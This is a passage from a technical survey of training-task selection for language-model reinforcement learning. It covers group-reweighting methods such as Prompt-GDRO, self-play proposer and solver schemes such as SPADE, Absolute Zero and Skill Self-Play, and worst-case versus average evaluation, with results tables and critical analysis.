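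The program's loss scaling may also contribute to this pattern. The program divides each group's loss by the group's share of the batch, so that common groups don't outweigh rare ones. A group with 2% of the prompts has its loss multiplied by 50, and early in training the well-solved groups are among the rare ones.

### Average gains and worst-group scores

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 14,100 maths problems. They tested the models on five sets of maths problems and one of science questions. The table gives pass@8 at the best checkpoint of each run, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets. Rollout-GDRO is a second method from the same paper.

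| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74% | 55.68% (+9.74%) | 56.14% (+10.64%) |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% (+13.13%) | 62.27% (+10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% (+8.96%) | 67.75% (+9.20%) |

Prompt-GDRO's gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Average single-attempt accuracy also rose on every benchmark at every size, though sometimes by very little.

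Pass@8 is close to the opposite of a worst-case measure, because it counts a problem as solved if even one of eight attempts succeeds. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model that always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@8 of only 90%, although its average accuracy is 90% rather than 50%. A method can therefore raise pass@8 without making a model reliable on any problem.

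Panaganti and colleagues report a worst-group score only in what they call a toy study on the MATH maths benchmark, not in their main experiments. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier version of group reweighting and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The earlier version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept about 24 active, so the groups must differ from the ten success groups in the main experiments. The study is some evidence that the method helps the weakest group, but there is much less evidence for this than for its effect on average accuracy.

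A worst-group score would mean little if prompts are grouped by their current success rate. As long as any prompt has a pass@8 below 10%, the worst group scores below 10% by definition, even if training shrinks that group. The number of prompts left in it would be a better measure.

Panaganti and colleagues prove that training approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, but only for fixed groups and, as with DRATS, under a convexity condition that neural networks do not meet. Even achieving the lowest possible loss would not guarantee a minimum success rate, because the loss does not track failure.

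### Giving hard prompts more attempts

Rollout-GDRO changes the number of attempts per prompt instead of the weights, using between 2 and 12 attempts while keeping the average at 4. Extra attempts are most useful where the learning signal is noisy. Panaganti and colleagues show that total noise is lowest when the number of attempts per prompt is proportional to the square root of a group's variance. If half of the prompts have nine times the variance of the other half, they should get 6 attempts each and the others 2.

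Extra attempts could do more for rarely solved prompts than a larger weight can. If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, 4 attempts include a success about 8% of the time, and 12 attempts about 22% of the time. But in practice, the program gave most of the extra attempts to groups that the model already solved fairly often. The gains were similar to those from Prompt-GDRO, and the researchers did not test the two methods together.

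### SPADE: rewarding a designer for useful hints

Prompt-GDRO can only choose among problems that people have already collected. In another line of work, a language model writes the tasks, as Alice did for Bob in asymmetric self-play. The model that writes the tasks is usually called the proposer, and the one that attempts them is called the solver.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, train one model in both roles. As proposer, or designer, it writes a small Python program that works as a game, with a starting state, rules for what each action does, and a reward. As solver, it plays. The designer's reward is based on an estimate of regret that does not need PAIRED's second agent, because the solver's best possible play is approximated by the same solver with a hint. Each cycle has five steps:

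1. The designer reads a random document about mathematics or science, together with earlier games that had high regret, and writes a new game.
2. A program starts the game and tries a few actions. If the game crashes, the designer tries again, up to five times.
3. The model, now able to read the game's source code, writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint should give the key idea but not the answer.
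4. The solver plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The estimated regret is the difference between the two average returns.
5. The solver trains on games played without the hint. After four rounds of training on the same set of 24 games, the designer's update follows and a new set replaces the old one.

In one example, the solver's average return rose from 0 to 1 when it got the hint, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65. If a game is impossible, the hint does not help and the estimated regret is zero. The estimate is also zero if a game is solvable but the hint is too poor to help. PAIRED has the same weakness when its antagonist is weak. The estimate can be too high if the hint reveals information that no player could have worked out.

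The check in step 2 catches games that do not run, but not games with wrong rules or unreachable goals. Liu and colleagues added two checks for a second kind of task, in which the solver must use simulated software tools. The first rejects a task if a test of success produces an error in the starting state under every random seed they try. In the second, a language model looks for goals that cannot be reached or are already met at the start.

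### What SPADE's designer earns in training

Liu and colleagues based the designer's reward only partly on estimated regret. The designer earns up to 0.6 for a game that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time without the hint, and this part falls to zero at win rates of 15% and 85%. It earns up to 0.4 for regret, with the full amount at a gain of 0.15. The next table applies these rules to five games with returns of 0 or 1.

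| Game | Win rate without hint | Win rate with hint | Reward for regret | Reward for win rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Won only with the hint | 0% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hint helps slightly | 50% | 65% | 0.4 | 0.6 | **1.0** |
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game with the largest regret receives a lower reward than a coin toss, from which the solver can learn nothing. Regret above 0.15 adds no reward, so training does not push the designer toward the tasks where the solver falls furthest short. In effect, the reward first selects games of medium difficulty and then favors the ones where a hint helps.

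The estimate is also noisy. With 16 plays of each kind, a useless hint on a game that the solver wins half the time would appear to raise the win rate by at least 0.15 nearly one time in five. For the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the estimated regret was negative for long periods. The program counts negative regret as zero, so the regret part of the reward would often have given the designer little guidance during those periods.

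Liu and colleagues prove a worst-case result for a simplified game in which the designer's only reward is the estimated regret. At any pure Nash equilibrium, the solver plays optimally on every valid game. If regret remained on any of them, the designer would gain by switching to that game, and the solver would gain by learning it.

The result relies on two strong assumptions: that the hint always raises the solver's return to the best achievable without a hint, and that the solver could learn to play that well on every game at once without hints. Together they imply that a policy with zero regret everywhere exists and that the designer can measure regret exactly. The theorem does not cover the combined reward from the table, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of a formal optimality result among SPADE's limitations.

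### Results and ablations

The next table gives the average score across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles, none of which supplied training tasks. The second column is for a fixed set of games that the same model wrote before training. RLVE is a set of 400 hand-built environments.

| Parameters | Before training | Fixed set of games | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
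| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | **44.1** |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | **55.5** |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | **58.3** |

Most of the gain was on puzzles similar to the generated games. For the largest model, scores on one group of mathematical puzzles rose from 45.0 to 63.3, while scores on a 2025 mathematics competition rose only from 61.5 to 62.8. The same model gained 13.9, 5.7 and 3.6 points on three tool-use benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did not train on a fixed set of tool-use tasks for comparison, so these gains do not show how much adapting the tasks helped.

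They also changed parts of the method for the largest model in the games setting. The scores below are for each version's best checkpoint on the same eight benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer earns reward for unusual success rates instead | 55.9 |
| No documents to draw on | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
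| Before training | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

With training, the share of the designer's physics games that printed the necessary formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Without outside documents, the designer's games became less varied, and at one point it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Access to documents thus mattered about as much as the memory that steers the designer towards high-regret games.

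The evidence for regret is weaker. The version that scored 55.9 replaced the whole combined reward, including the part for medium win rates, with a reward for games whose success rate was far from the recent average for that skill. A game that the solver always won could therefore earn as much as one it always lost. Full SPADE might have done better because of regret or because of the preference for medium difficulty. A version with only the win-rate part would separate the two, but Liu and colleagues do not report one. All of the scores are averages, so none measures the worst tail.

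### How other proposers earn reward

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses one model as proposer and solver. Its tasks are about short programs, and it checks answers by running the code. The proposer earns 1 − v, where v is the solver's success rate, but nothing for a task the solver never solves. Apart from that exception, this reward equals exact regret on any task where the best achievable return is 1.

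The exception keeps the proposer from earning reward for impossible tasks, but it also removes the incentive to propose worst-case tasks. A solvable task that the solver always fails earns the proposer nothing, even though it has the largest possible regret. A similar score had mixed results in experiments by Rutherford and colleagues.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, pay the proposer

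1 − 2|v − ½|

for each valid task. The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds, like learnability up to scale and the exact shape of the curve. They warn that a proposer rewarded for difficulty alone often writes faulty or unsolvable tasks, the language-model version of a maze with the goal walled off. An ambiguous question could also look half-solved if the answer key accepts only one of two reasonable answers.

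Huang and colleagues guide the proposer with a library of skills, each containing instructions, examples and programs that check the task. The solver then attempts each task several times, and the task counts as valid only if the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's. This removes many faulty tasks, but it would also remove a correct task if the solver's most common answer were wrong. For example, if 30% of the attempts gave the right answer and 40% gave the same wrong answer, this check would discard the task, even though a designer concerned about the worst case would want to keep it. They report gains of up to 42.9 percentage points on tool use and 12.0 on logic puzzles, again as averages.

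A proposer can also work without being rewarded for its choices. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model configure a program that generates grid puzzles, in which several characters have to reach their goals without colliding. After each round of training, the model read a summary of its failures and chose the mix of map sizes, the number of holes, and how often a character had to wait for another. The model was trained on puzzles with two characters and tested on puzzles with three to five.

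The results include a breakdown by map size, which makes it possible to compare the worst size as well as the average:

| Characters | Average, random settings | Average, model's settings | Worst map size, random settings | Worst map size, model's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.4% | 51.7% | 19.3% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 8.0% |

With three characters, performance on the worst map size improved slightly more than the average. With five, the difference on the worst size was one puzzle out of 150. The model made these improvements without an explicit worst-case objective, perhaps because its summary listed failures separately for each map size.

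The rewards compare as follows:

| System | What the proposer earns | Closest to | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Failure rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds | Regret, except on unsolved tasks | None |
| SPADE, simplified game | Gain from the hint | Regret | At equilibrium, with strong assumptions |
| SPADE, actual training | Medium win rate plus a capped gain from the hint | Mostly learnability | None |
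| Skill Self-Play | Most for valid tasks solved half the time | Learnability | None |
| *From Trainee to Trainer* | No reward for its choices | Neither | None |

### Measuring whether models are right every time

Average accuracy can also hide occasional failures on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try.

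A stricter score counts only consistent success across repeated tries and the related questions in a family. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model gave at least one correct answer in every family, so no family was beyond its ability.

Much of the drop follows from requiring several correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, four answers are all correct about 89% of the time. If the errors had come from prompts that the model always failed, and those prompts were few and in only a few families, the stricter score would have stayed closer to the single-try score. The models seem to make occasional mistakes across many families. The task selection methods described here could miss these mistakes, because a prompt that a model solves 97% of the time has low regret and low learnability.

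Visual perception, however, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues score each family strictly but then average over families, so a model could still score well overall while failing badly at one kind of question. A worst-case evaluation would also include the result for the weakest of the exam's 20 subcategories.
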